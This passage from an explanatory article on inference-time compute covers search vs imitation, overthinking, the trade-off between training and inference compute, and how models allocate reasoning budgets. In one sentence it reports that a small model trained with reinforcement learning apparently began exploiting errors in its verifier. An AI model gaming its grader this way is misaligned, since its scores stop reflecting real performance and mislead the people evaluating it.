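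Reinforcement learning gives a language model less precise feedback than tree search gives a Go program. Jang gives the example of two evenly matched Go programs that play 100 games of 300 moves each. One wins 51 games because it made a single better move in one of them. If training rewards every move in the games it won, nearly all the rewarded moves are ones it would have made anyway. Tree search instead suggests a better choice for each move. A reasoning model may write 100,000 tokens before its answer is graded, and the simplest training methods reward the useful and useless parts of a successful attempt equally. This could be one reason reasoning models write more than they need to.

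### Copying searches or learning from results

Developers can teach a model to search by having it copy successful searches, or by letting it make its own attempts and telling it which ones succeeded. Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal*, prove that under certain conditions the second approach is better, and that its advantage grows with the amount of compute used at inference.

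In this setting, a model may write up to H tokens. It scores nothing until a correct solution appears, then one point for every remaining token. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, a model that finds the solution after 300 scores about 700, so the score rewards both correctness and speed. The copying method uses n correct solutions from an expert. The verification method trains a verifier on n of the model's own attempts, each labelled with its score.

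The proof shows that, up to constants and logarithms, copying can fall short of the best expert by H/√n, while the verification method falls short by at most H/n, where H is the budget and n is the amount of training data. If H and n are both 10,000, these values are 100 and 1. If both rise to 40,000, copying's shortfall doubles to 200, while the verification method's bound stays at 1. The gap therefore grows as √H when training data grows in proportion to the budget.

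Copying does badly because correct searches vary so much. One expert solution may go straight to the answer, while another may try five dead ends first. Both count as correct, so copying provides no basis for preferring one, whereas scores identify the better attempts directly. Copying also needs a great deal of data to learn such a varied pattern.

The result depends on three conditions. First, the original model's attempts at the same problem must vary widely in how quickly they reach the answer. Second, the model must have a reasonable chance of producing attempts that score clearly above its own average, since otherwise there are no good attempts to select using the scores. Third, the amount of training data must grow at least in proportion to the token budget. Setlur and colleagues checked the second condition for a Llama model on MATH and found that about a quarter of its correct attempts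 were far enough above average.

The bound on copying is a worst case, so copying does this badly for at least one expert, but not for every expert. The proof also considers only experts whose solutions resemble what the original model might write. A much stronger teacher could supply knowledge the model lacks, which may be why imitation widened coverage in Cai and colleagues' experiments.

Experiments on MATH compared two methods using Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. In the copying method, the model learned to imitate chains of wrong solutions that ended in a correct one. In the verification method, the model wrote separate solutions and a trained scorer chose one. Verification matched copying's performance with an eighth of the inference compute or a sixth of the training data. But copying did better on problems where the model's attempts varied little, partly because the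 scorer made mistakes.

This is indirect evidence about long reasoning, because the winning method on MATH was best-of-N. Setlur and colleagues tested reinforcement learning only on an artificial puzzle, using GPT-2 XL, a small, old model. Its performance stayed close to the expert's until the token budget became large, then fell slightly behind, probably because the model had begun to exploit errors in the verifier.

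They also tested s1, the predecessor of s1.1, by forcing it to reason for longer. With equal compute, this was less accurate than generating many short attempts and using a trained scorer to choose among them. Wang and colleagues had found long reasoning far more efficient than separate attempts for s1.1, but they chose among the attempts by majority vote. The advantage of long reasoning over repeated attempts may therefore depend on how good the verifier is.

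### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

Researchers often use "overthinking" to mean reasoning past the point where it helps. Overthinking is easy to misjudge from a model's ordinary answers, because models tend to write more about harder problems. Suppose a model writes 1,000 tokens on easy problems and gets 90% right, and writes 10,000 on hard problems and gets 40% right. Its long answers are less accurate than its short ones, but if it would have solved only 20% of the hard problems with 1,000 tokens, the extra reasoning doubled its accuracy on them.

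Forcing a model to reason for a set length avoids this confusion, since researchers can compare lengths on the same problems. But a model that has to continue past the point where it would normally stop may replace a correct answer with a wrong one, and such errors may be poor evidence of how it behaves when the length isn't set for it.

The clearest harm appears in tests that force a model to keep working on its answer. When PaLM 2-S* had to keep revising, it changed 38% of its correct answers to wrong ones. But s1.1-32B and QwQ-32B improved when Wang and colleagues made them reason for longer. In tests on obscure facts, longer reasoning produced more invented answers and no more correct ones.

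*The Illusion of Test-Time Reasoning in Multimodal Retrieval* (Lee, December 2026) tested five models that find matching text, images and videos. The models write out some reasoning before converting an item into the list of numbers used for matching, and Lee ran each one with and without this reasoning. The reasoning brought small gains, mostly on video tasks, which were statistically significant for only three of the five models. After a simple correction to the numbers, which needs no training, the gains were significant for only two.

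Replacing the models' own reasoning with a short text consistently worked better and took a fraction of the computation. Lee concludes that a reasoning trace matters mainly through the information it carries about the answer, and that most of the benefit came from how developers had trained the models. These results are stronger evidence that the reasoning wasted computation than that it did harm, since removing it didn't generally make the models more accurate.

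Tests that only observe effort support weaker conclusions. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) gives models 161 questions about scientific images, along with tools for running code and inspecting the images. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 60% and GPT-6.1 Sol 59%, although Claude made 3.6 times as many tool calls per task. Claude might still have scored much lower without the extra calls, because the two models may differ in how much they can make out in an image before using tools. To find out, someone would have to limit how many calls a single model can make. Similarly, designers of controllers that cut reasoning short need to know what would have happened if the model had continued.

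### Reasoning about what a model failed to see

Reasoning can't supply facts that a model lacks or details it missed in a picture. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) provides recent evidence of this from 544 questions that people find easy. To answer one, a model has to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. For another, it has to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

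The researchers tested 18 models. The best five answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged only 85.8% when they had to be right on every repeated try and every close variant of a question. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Extra reasoning helped far less on these questions than on those about text and symbols.

A likely explanation is that the model loses details when it converts a picture into the internal numbers it reasons with. Under the data-processing inequality, a rule from information theory, processing a signal cannot add information about its source. If the internal numbers no longer show whether the third mug is steaming, a thousand tokens of careful counting won't recover that detail. When a question is about text, the model can reread all the words. A tool that enlarges part of the picture could help with the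 mugs because it gives the model new information, much as a search tool helped with obscure facts.

But missing information is probably only part of the explanation. The best five models reached 100% when one success in four tries was enough, so they could sometimes answer questions they usually got wrong. Some of those successes may be lucky guesses, since a picture with a few mugs allows only a few plausible counts. Others suggest that the model had the detail but didn't use it reliably. Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one of five leading models had failed, so the 73% describes failures on those questions, and the share could be different for the pictures people ordinarily ask about.

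## How much inference compute replaces how much training compute

A developer who wants better answers can give a model more inference compute on each problem or use more training compute to get a better model. The exchange rate between the two is the factor by which inference compute must rise to keep performance equal after a tenfold cut in training compute. At an exchange rate of 15, a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs 15 times as much inference compute to do as well. If the rate stays the same for a second tenfold cut, a model trained with a hundredth of the compute needs 225 times as much.

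A graph can show the trade-off, with training compute along the bottom and inference compute up the side, both in orders of magnitude. A curve of equal performance joins all the combinations that reach one level, such as 70% on a test. The curve slopes down to the right in the middle of the graph, because a better-trained model needs less search. A higher exchange rate makes the slope steeper.

The curve is roughly L-shaped. It is vertical at the left end because a model with so little training can't reach that level, however much it searches. It is flat at the right end because even the best model needs some computation to answer, and further training can't remove it. The exchange rate is infinite on the vertical part and 1 on the flat part, where a cut in training compute requires no extra inference compute.

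Between the ends, the rate depends on how much each kind of compute would add. Suppose ten times as much training compute would raise a score by 12 percentage points, and ten times as much inference compute would raise it by 10. Making up for a tenfold cut in training then takes 12/10, or 1.2, orders of magnitude of inference compute, which is a factor of about 16. As a formula:

log₁₀(exchange rate) ≈ gain from ten times the training compute / gain from ten times the inference compute

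The denominator measures the value of further computation on a problem. As it approaches zero, the exchange rate grows without limit.

### Training and search in Hex

The cleanest measurement comes from *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021), which studied the board game Hex. In Hex, two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board, and each tries to connect two opposite sides. Jones trained about 200 agents with AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero that learns in much the same way. The boards ranged from 3×3 to 9×9, and the networks from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. Jones saved 2,800 snapshots of the agents during training and had each pair of snapshots play 1,024 games.

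Jones rated the agents on the Elo scale, which is used in chess to predict results from the difference between two players' ratings. Below a certain amount of training compute, the agents played no better than at random. Each step up in board size multiplied that minimum by four and the compute needed for perfect play by seven. Between the minimum and perfect play, ten times as much training compute added about 500 Elo points. Doubling it therefore added about 150, enough to win roughly two games in three against an agent trained with half as much.

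Paul Christiano pointed out to Jones that a simple model gives the same figure. Each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the player with the highest number wins. If one player draws 200 numbers and the other 100, each of the 300 is equally likely to be the highest, so the first player wins with probability 2/3. Jones suggests that Hex might work the same way, with each player picking the best strategy from a pool whose size is proportional to its compute, but says the match could be a coincidence.

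Christiano's model matches Jones's Hex results less closely when the difference in compute is larger. In the model, a player with ten times its opponent's compute wins 10 games in 11 (91%), which corresponds to a lead of 400 Elo points. Jones's agents gained about 500 points from ten times the compute, which implies a 95% win rate. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) reports a similar relationship between strength and compute in two other games, Connect Four and Pentago.

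All of these agents used a search tree of 64 positions, both in training and in the rated games. To measure the trade-off between training and inference compute, Jones took snapshots of agents trained on the 9×9 board and varied the tree from 1 position to 512. Each snapshot's rating followed an S-shaped curve as the tree grew. Comparing combinations that reached the same rating, Jones found that a tenfold increase in training compute replaced about a fifteenfold increase in inference compute. For networks of the same size, an agent with ten times the training could therefore match the rating of one that searches 225 positions while searching only 15. With a hundred times the training, it would need only one position, which is the smallest possible search.

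Jones had thought inference compute was much cheaper than training compute, and was surprised that one could so easily substitute for the other. Jones suggests this is because a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play in all of them. But a search helps only in that position, so the agent has to search again on the next move.

### Estimates for other techniques

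Hex is a game with a definite winner, and the rate for language models could be quite different. In 2023, Villalobos and Atkinson estimated how much of one kind of compute developers could trade for the other using several techniques. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* reproduces their estimates in orders of magnitude. The table converts them into multiples, and its last column is calculated from the other two.

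| Technique | Largest cut in training compute | Rise in inference compute that makes up for it | Average exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the balance between model size and training data | 16-fold | 5-fold | 4 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 40-fold | 40-fold | 10 |
| Pruning (removing weights that matter little) | about 10-fold | about 10-fold | 10 |
| Repeated attempts, expensive to check | 10-fold | 28-fold | 28 |
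| Repeated attempts, cheap to check | 1,000-fold | 1,000,000-fold | 100 |

Of the methods in the table, repeated attempts with a check that takes little compute replace the least training compute for a given increase in inference compute, but they keep working over by far the widest range. A proof checker or a set of tests can sort through a million attempts, so the search can continue long after its returns have become small. Where checking takes a lot of compute, extra inference stops replacing training after a 28-fold increase in inference compute. The precision ceiling is a plausible reason.

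Villalobos and Atkinson's rule of thumb was that each technique saves about one order of magnitude of training or inference compute in exchange for somewhat more than one order of magnitude of the other. For tree search, the range over which this trade is possible shrinks suddenly to nothing as the model approaches perfect performance, when it no longer needs to look ahead. Their estimates include no figure for written-out reasoning and predate models trained to reason at length.

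Epoch AI used these estimates to work out how a developer should divide its compute. Let T be the compute spent on training and I the compute spent on all inference over the model's life. Suppose that cutting training by β orders of magnitude requires α more orders of magnitude of inference. Moving a distance t along the curve of equal performance changes the total to:

10^(−βt) × T + 10^(αt) × I

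If the current division is the cheapest, a small move in either direction saves nothing. Setting the derivative of total cost to zero at t = 0 gives αI = βT. At an exchange rate of 10, α and β are equal, so the developer should spend the same on training and inference. At a rate of 100, α is twice β, so training should get two thirds of the spending.

Epoch AI checks this with a hypothetical lab that has 300 units of compute and an exchange rate of 100. Starting from an even split of 150 units each, the lab can raise training compute by 0.1 orders of magnitude, to 189 units, and cut inference compute by 0.2, to 95, without changing performance. Its total compute falls to about 283 units. One kind of spending would be ten times the other only if α were ten times β or a tenth of it, and none of the estimates is close to that. OpenAI's roughly even split between inference and research in 2025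 fits this prediction, although its research spending covers much more than training the models it released.

### Search against a model 14 times larger

Snell and colleagues compared extra inference compute with extra training compute on MATH. Their small model, PaLM 2-S*, searched for its answers, and a model with about 14 times as many weights answered once. They gave both sides the same total training and inference compute.

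Training takes about 6 operations per weight for each token, three times as many as inference. A model with M times as many weights, trained on the same data, therefore takes M times as much compute both to train and to run. If the developer keeps the small model, it can spend the whole difference on search, which multiplies the tokens the small model can use by:

M + 3 × (training tokens / inference tokens) × (M − 1)

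Here, inference tokens are all the tokens the model would generate in use without extra search. If people use the model only a little, the compute saved on training is divided among few questions, so each gets a large search. The first two columns below give the three levels of use that Snell and colleagues tested and the search each level allows when M is 14. The third column gives the small model's inference compute as a multiple of the large model's, and the fourth gives the exchange rate at which the two sides would tie.

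| Inference tokens per training token | Multiple of tokens for the small model | Inference compute relative to the large model | Break-even exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 258 | 18 | 13 |
| 0.79 | 63 | 4.5 | 3.7 |
| 22 | 16 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

On easy and medium problems, where the small model already had some success, search with the small model generally beat the large model when use was light. On the easiest problems it stayed ahead even with heavy use, so the exchange rate there was about 1.1 or less, meaning the small model matched one answer from the large model with hardly any more inference compute. On the hardest problems search helped very little, and the large model was usually the better choice. Wherever the large model won even with light use, the exchange rate was above 13 and may have been infinite.

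The comparison favours search in two ways. First, the large model did not use search, while Snell and colleagues used the answer key to sort the problems by difficulty and chose the small model's best strategy for each level. Second, they enlarged the model without adding training data. A developer with that much more training compute would normally increase both model size and training data, and the resulting model would be harder to beat.

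They also treated the small model as fixed, although a developer who expects to use search could train a different one. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) starts from the Chinchilla rule, which recommends about 20 tokens of training data per weight. The rule is meant to give the best model for a given amount of training compute, without counting the compute needed to run it. Under the rule, weights and data grow at about the same rate, so ten times the training compute gives a model with about 3.2 times as many weights. A smaller model trained on far more data does slightly worse per attempt but can make more attempts with the same inference compute.

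Roberts and colleagues compared 106 models with 5 million to 901 million weights on eight simple tests. With equal training and inference compute, the best small models trained on extra data beat the best models from the standard range on all eight tests. In a test of completing passages, a model with 37 million weights reached 49.9% coverage, compared with 27.3% for one with 455 million. The inference budget allowed the smaller model about 27 attempts and the larger one about two. The smaller model was trained on about 3,100 tokens per weight, and the larger one on about 20.

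These coverage figures assume a perfect check, and on one test the comparison was between 0.14% and 0.07%. Still, the two models in each pair used the same amount of training compute but needed very different amounts of inference compute to reach the same coverage. The exchange rate between training and inference compute therefore depends partly on how a developer spent the training compute.

### The rate for recent models

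Leading developers rarely publish how much compute they used to train a model, and outsiders cannot repeat Jones's experiment on their models. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) instead combines public test results with estimates of each model's training compute. It sorts models into bands by training compute and averages the ten best scores at each level of token use. Models with more training compute scored higher at every token budget, and in all bands the gains from extra tokens shrank as budgets grew.

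To estimate how much inference compute replaces training compute, Ruiloba Portilla compared how many tokens models with different amounts of training compute needed to score 70% on GPQA, the graduate-level science test. Models trained with about 10²⁵ operations needed 111,300 tokens, and models trained with about 10²⁴ needed 1.6 million, which is about 14.4 times as many, or 1.16 orders of magnitude more. The study instead gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be a factor of 25. On a test of reasoning over long documents, models trained with a tenth of the compute needed about ten times as many tokens.

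Ruiloba Portilla's factor of 14 doesn't confirm Jones's 15, because Jones counted computation and Ruiloba Portilla counted tokens. A model trained with less compute usually takes less computation per token. If the models in the lower band had 3.2 times fewer active weights, as the Chinchilla rule would suggest, 14.4 times the tokens would be only about 4.6 times the computation. Their real sizes vary, and developers haven't published the sizes of many of them.

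The study also pools different models. Those that used 1.6 million tokens may be newer than those that used fewer, or may have had better training in reasoning. Some small models learned from the outputs of larger ones, but their training compute doesn't include what was used to train the larger models. So the figure shows which combinations of training compute and tokens have reached 70%, but it doesn't show how a given model would have done with a larger token budget.

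A comparison within one family avoids much of this. OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b on the same day, and the larger one took about nine times as much compute to train. For each token, the smaller model uses 3.6 billion of its weights and the larger uses 5.1 billion, so the larger model needs only about 1.4 times as much computation per token. Users can set either model to low, medium or high reasoning effort. The larger model scored higher at every token budget.

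The benefit from extra tokens varied widely between tests. On SciCode, a set of programming problems from scientific research, the larger model gained 5.15 times as much as the smaller one. On tau2-bench, which tests agents in customer-service conversations, the smaller model gained more. The calculation compares gains per tenfold increase in tokens, although Ruiloba Portilla describes them as gains per token.

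Each gain is calculated from two points, one at low effort and one at high, which can't show whether a curve is beginning to rise or about to level off. A ratio can also be large because the smaller model gained almost nothing. If each model follows an S-shaped curve, as Jones's agents do, the smaller model may still have been on the flat beginning of its curve on SciCode, while the larger one may already have been near the top of its curve on tau2-bench. This explanation fits Ruiloba Portilla's finding that the larger model's advantage tended to be greater on harder tests, although the tests didn't follow that pattern exactly.

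### Why the rate varies and where it breaks down

With a perfect verifier and a low base success rate, the number of attempts a model needs is inversely proportional to that success rate. Suppose a tenfold cut in training compute gives a model with 3.2 times fewer weights, so each attempt takes 3.2 times less compute. If the cut also halves the success rate, the smaller model needs twice as many attempts, and the exchange rate (its total inference compute divided by the larger model's) is 2/3.2, or about 0.6. The smaller model then takes less compute both to train and to run. If the cut divides the success rate by 50, the exchange rate is about 16. If the cut reduces the success rate to zero, no number of attempts is enough, and the exchange rate is infinite.

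A small difference in skill can matter much more on a long task than on a short one. Suppose the larger model gets each step of a task right 95% of the time and the smaller one 90%, and one wrong step ruins the attempt. On a task with 10 steps, the smaller model needs about two attempts to match one attempt by the larger model. On a task with 100 steps, it needs about 220, and the exchange rate rises from about 0.7 to about 70.

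With an imperfect verifier, inference compute stops being able to replace training compute sooner. For example, a weak model with a precision ceiling of 50% can't equal a model that scores 60%, however much inference compute it uses. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) is consistent with this. In its simplified mathematical model, drawing more candidates beats adding training data if the scorer is good and the task is easy enough, but the advantage shrinks as the task gets harder.

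Studies of models that handle images and text disagree about whether extra inference compute lets small models match larger ones. *On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models* found that small models with extra inference compute often came close to larger ones and sometimes beat them, but that the same methods lowered scores on tests of pure perception. *Rethinking Model Efficiency* (2026) found that small models with long reasoning did worse and took longer than larger models that answered in a few words. Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of tests, since it takes a very large amount of inference compute to replace training compute when a small model has missed a detail of the picture.

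Extra training can also stop helping while extra search still helps. In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) fitted curves to the Pythia models' results on grade-school mathematics, using checkpoints that spanned five orders of magnitude of training compute. With one attempt per problem, the fitted curve levelled off at about 14%. With about 100 attempts, the curve no longer levelled off, and coverage rose more steeply with training compute. So for these models, training and search each increased the benefit of the other. The 14% limit probably reflects the Pythia models' training data, since models trained on other data have passed it with a single attempt.

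A plateau in performance as inference compute increases can be misleading too. McFadyen and colleagues point out that a model may stop improving because a test limits its turns or time, or handles a full context badly. In their own tests, a model that had filled most of its context replaced the earlier text with a summary and continued, and performance on some kinds of task kept improving well past the usual budgets. Ruiloba Portilla notes that the public results behind the 2026 estimate don't capture repeated attempts with a filter to choose among them. Where a verifier is available, a curve that looks vertical in those results may still have some slope.

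## Deciding when to stop and where to spend

Most of the studies so far fixed a budget in advance and measured the results. In practice, a developer or the model has to decide when to give up on a problem and which problem to work on next. The theory's rule for a single problem is to continue as long as the expected gain outweighs the resources used.

### When to give up on a problem

Suppose a correct answer is worth $100, each attempt costs $1, and a perfect check immediately identifies a correct answer. If the reasoner knows the base success rate p, the next attempt brings in $100 × p on average, so it is worth making whenever p is above 1%. Failures don't change a known rate, so the reasoner should either continue until it succeeds or never start.

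Usually p is unknown. If the reasoner starts by treating all rates from 0 to 1 as equally likely (a uniform prior), its estimate of p after n failures is 1/(n + 2), so the next attempt has an expected gain of $100/(n + 2). This gain falls to $1 after 98 failures, and the reasoner should then give up.

Suppose instead that the rates follow a beta distribution with α = 0.2 and β = 9.8. The average success rate is 2%, but most problems are nearly hopeless and a few are fairly easy. After n failures, the estimated success rate is 0.2/(10 + n), so the next attempt has an expected gain of $20/(10 + n). The reasoner should give up after 10 failures, when that gain has fallen to the $1 an attempt costs. If every problem had a success rate of exactly 2%, it should never give up, because each attempt would bring in $2 on average.

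The table shows what happens when the reasoner uses the right limit for each kind of problem, and when it uses the wrong one.

| Success rates | Gives up after | Chance of an answer | Average spending | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 98 failures | 99% | $5 | $94 |
| Uniform | 10 failures | 91% | $3 | $88 |
| Beta(0.2, 9.8) | 10 failures | 13% | $9 | $4 |
| Beta(0.2, 9.8) | 98 failures | 39% | $71 | −$32 |

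Too much optimism costs more here than too much pessimism. A reasoner that gives up too soon on the first kind of problem loses $6 of profit, while one that persists too long on the second kind turns a small profit into a large loss, even though it solves three times as many problems.

The myopic rule, which looks only one step ahead, doesn't stop too early here. A success ends the search and a failure only lowers the estimate, so once the next attempt isn't worth $1, no later attempt will be either.

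This argument doesn't hold when a failed attempt makes the next one more likely to succeed. For example, an agent may learn from an error message what was wrong with its program. The argument also doesn't hold for long reasoning, where the first half of a proof may be useless without the second.

Answers can also differ in quality instead of being right or wrong. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) treats this case as Pandora's box, a problem that the economist Martin Weitzman solved in the 1970s. The player pays a fee to open each box and see the reward inside. When all the boxes are alike, the player should stop once the best reward so far reaches the threshold where the expected improvement from another box equals the fee. For example, if answers are equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 1 and generating each one takes compute worth 0.02 on the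 same scale, the threshold is 0.8, and reaching it takes five answers on average.

A developer rarely knows how good a model's answers to a new question will be. *BEACON* (2025) describes a system that estimates this from the first few answers, updates the estimate with each new one, and keeps sampling while the expected improvement outweighs the additional computation. The system samples longer when the quality of the next answer is harder to predict.

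Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, point out that stopping a single chain of reasoning early improves accuracy only if the model's current answer is more likely to be right than the one it would finish with. A monitor that predicts only whether the final answer will be right can't make this comparison.

Zhou and colleagues looked at 379 points where a small reasoning model already had the correct answer to a MATH problem. Continuing lowered accuracy by an average of 3.6 percentage points, mostly because of a few problems. It couldn't have raised accuracy, since every answer was already right, and a controller wouldn't know which points those were. Across six models, they also found that when accuracy fell as budgets grew, it was because the mix of problems the models were still working on had changed. The chains still running kept or improved their answers.

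### Sharing a budget among problems

A reasoner with several problems and one budget should spend each unit of computation where it adds the most. Suppose it must divide ten attempts in advance between two problems of equal worth, with base success rates of 50% and 10%. By the coverage formula, the first four attempts at the easier problem raise the chance of solving it by 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.0625, while those at the harder one add 0.1, 0.09, 0.081 and so on. The ten largest gains come from four attempts at the easier problem and six at the harder one. This allocation solves 1.41 problems on average, compared with 1.38 for an even split. A third problem with a success rate of 0.1% would get no attempts.

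The reasoner can reach the same division by setting a threshold for how much each attempt must add. If it makes every attempt that adds more than 0.055, it again makes four attempts at one problem and six at the other. This lets it decide about each problem separately, and it can raise or lower the threshold until the total number of attempts fits the budget. If one problem is worth twice as many points, its gains count double.

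### How models divide a budget

Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, tested whether models do anything like this. They gave seven reasoning models exams of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics problems, with a single token budget for each exam. The models saw all the problems and their point values at the start, and could work in any order, skip problems or come back to them.

The models mostly worked through the questions in order and put less effort into later ones. On 20-question exams, the correlation between a question's position and the number of tokens it received was −0.48. The correlation between effort and points was only +0.11. Harder questions got somewhat more tokens on short exams, but this effect mostly disappeared on long ones. Fan and colleagues conclude that a model keeps going once it has started a hard question, without having decided beforehand that the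 question deserves more effort.

Working through questions in order does no harm when they look alike and carry equal points. To test a case where it could do harm, the researchers put the hardest questions first and gave them the fewest points. The two strongest models in the study, both DeepSeek-V4 models, still tended to work in order and scored 16 to 19 percentage points lower than when the easy, valuable questions came first. The five smaller models lost little on average.

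The researchers also had each model attempt every question separately, with up to 40,960 tokens, to estimate which questions offered the most points per token. On exams with ten questions and random point values, models chose the best-value questions no more often than they would have by chance. They used about a third of their reasoning tokens on questions they had failed when attempting them separately. Some of that effort may have been reasonable, since failing a question once doesn't prove that a model can't solve it.

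Telling the models to plan how they divided their effort made them spread it over more questions. On 20-question exams, the five smaller models worked seriously on 54% of the questions, up from 40%. But the correlation between effort and points fell from 0.16 to 0.08, so they weren't choosing better questions.

On twenty-question exams, all seven models scored higher when each question had its own prompt and an equal share of the budget than when the models divided the budget themselves. The average difference was 5 points, part of which may come from removing the distraction of the other questions. On five-question exams, the models scored 2.6 points higher when they divided the budget themselves.

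*TRIAGE* (Al Nazi and Roy Dipta, 2026) tests how well models plan before starting any work. Each model received sets of about 30 problems, with half the tokens it had previously used to attempt the whole set. It had to choose which problems to attempt, in what order, and how many tokens to use on each. The score compares this plan with the model's recorded results. A score of 0 matches a random order, and 1 matches a planner who knew which problems the model would solve and how many tokens each would take.

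Across 20 models, some tested both with and without extended reasoning, the average score was 0.10 when the token allocations were only advice and −0.60 when they were binding. Under binding allocations, a problem that received fewer tokens than the model had originally used earned nothing, but its tokens still counted as used up. The negative score exaggerates how bad the plans were, because the random-order baseline had no binding allocations.

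Al Nazi and Roy Dipta kept the problems each plan chose and their order, but split the budget equally among them. This recovered 57% of the gap between the advisory and binding scores. Giving each problem its recorded token use plus 20% instead recovered 89%. Most of the loss therefore came from poor guesses about how many tokens each problem would take. These guesses were poor even when the set contained only problems the model had already solved.

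Extended reasoning made models more accurate but didn't consistently improve their plans. It did help them recognise questions that nobody could answer from the information given. In ten models tested with and without extended reasoning, the average share of these questions they left out of their plans rose from 26% without it to 47% with it.

Reasoning can also help a model decide when to stop. *Late but Valuable* (2026) tests Claude Haiku 5.5, a small current model from Anthropic, on decisions where no further work could finish before the deadline, which the model had to infer from the times it was given. It chose the best action in 74 of 1,200 cases when it answered immediately, and in 668 when it reasoned first. But reasoning takes time, and the share of answers that arrived within ten seconds fell from 99.8% at low reasoning effort to 91.1% at high effort.

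### Training better allocation

Developers can train a model to reason only as long as it helps. De Sabbata, Sumers and Griffiths (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, based a training reward on the value of computation:

Reward = log P(correct answer with the reasoning) − log P(correct answer without it) − γ × log(number of reasoning tokens)

The first two terms measure how much the reasoning raises the probability the model gives to the correct answer, and γ sets the penalty for length. For each training question, the model wrote four chains of reasoning. The researchers kept the correct chain with the highest reward and trained the model to imitate it.

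On four sets of questions about science, common sense, mathematics and logic, three small models trained this way wrote 36% to 37% fewer tokens than with ordinary step-by-step prompting, and 20% to 27% fewer than after a similar training method that rewarded only correctness. Accuracy stayed about the same or rose. The models also became better at matching the number of tokens to the difficulty of the question. Llama-3-8B used an average of 27 tokens on easy questions and about 100 on hard ones, down from 57 and 132 with prompting.

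This reward differs from the value of computation when the goal is a correct answer. Raising the probability of the correct answer from 1% to 10% gives a reward of 2.3 before the length penalty, while raising it from 45% to 55% gives 0.2, although only the second change is likely to affect which answer the model chooses. Keeping only correct chains limits this problem. The experiments used chains of 100 to 200 tokens, far shorter than those of current reasoning models.

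Another approach leaves the model unchanged and trains a small program to decide how many answers the model should generate for each question. In *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization*, Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the accuracy of a majority vote among 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 answers on each question. They then subtracted a penalty for each answer, as in the example with two problems, and found the number of answers that scored highest. They trained a classifier to predict this number from simple features of the question and a quick estimate of the model's uncertainty. The best number was one for both easy and hopeless questions, and larger for questions of medium difficulty.

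On MATH problems, with a budget averaging three answers per question, the classifier raised DeepSeek-V3's accuracy from 51.7% to 57.5%. This comparison favors the classifier, because the 51.7% came from a fixed policy that used only two answers per question, and a vote between two is no better than a single answer. Randomly allocating the whole budget gave 53.4%, so choosing the right questions added about four points. The classifier also used slightly fewer answers than the random policy. On grade-school problems, it reached 96.5% with 1.68 answers per question, while the random policy reached 95.2% with 2.98.

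Predicting the right budget is still difficult. In a test on pooled data from three models, the classifier chose the ideal number of answers for 82% of questions, but a fixed budget of one answer would have been ideal for about 75%.

A budget chosen in advance can't be adjusted for what happens during the reasoning. In *MetaCtrl*, Wen, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a controller with 4 billion weights to guide a separate reasoning model as it works. At paragraph breaks, the controller lets the model continue or adds a short instruction to be more concise, skip ahead or finish. During training, a correct answer earned 1 point plus a bonus of up to 0.5 for using fewer tokens than other correct attempts at the same problem. A wrong answer lost 1 point whatever its length, so ending a failed attempt early didn't improve the score.

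With the 7-billion-weight model used in training, average accuracy on four mathematics and science tests rose from 53.3% to 59.0%, and the model wrote 47% fewer tokens. The controller also worked with models it wasn't trained with. Qwen3-14B's accuracy rose from 71.0% to 74.1% with 54% fewer tokens, and a 32-billion-weight model's accuracy stayed about the same with 46% fewer. These reductions don't account for the controller's own computation, which could matter when the controller is more than half the size of the model it guides.

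Much larger general-purpose models did worse as controllers. GPT-5.6 Luna cut the 7-billion-weight model's tokens on AIME problems by 59%, but accuracy fell from 50% to 30%. It often told the model to hurry on difficult problems. Before training, Wen and colleagues' controller did this too, letting the model continue at under 1% of decision points on the hardest MATH problems. Training raised that share to 77%. When the researchers doubled the bonus for short answers, the model wrote even less, but accuracy fell on all five tests in this comparison.

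For agents, the benefit of careful reasoning may appear many steps later. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PORA*, measured it by running the same task twice from the same point, once with a short reasoning allowance for the next step and once with a long one. Both runs then followed the same policy to the end. The difference in their final results estimates the value of the longer reasoning, including the later mistakes it prevents. A small controller learned to predict that difference and weigh it against the budget that later steps would need.

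On programming problems, the controller matched the accuracy of always reasoning at length (73.8% compared with 73.0%), while the agent wrote about half as many tokens. On two of three tests of using stored memories, it scored 3.9 and 6.5 percentage points higher than always reasoning at length, and on the third it scored 2.6 points lower. Some of these controllers learned from at most 24 pairs of runs, so a small amount of the right data may be enough.

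### Evidence from chess players

People face the same problem in timed chess, where a minute spent on one move isn't available for later ones. Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, studied about 12.5 million online games. For each position, they used a chess program to find the best move after a shallow search and after a deep one. They measured the benefit of computation as how much the chance of winning improved by playing the deep search's move instead of the shallow search's.

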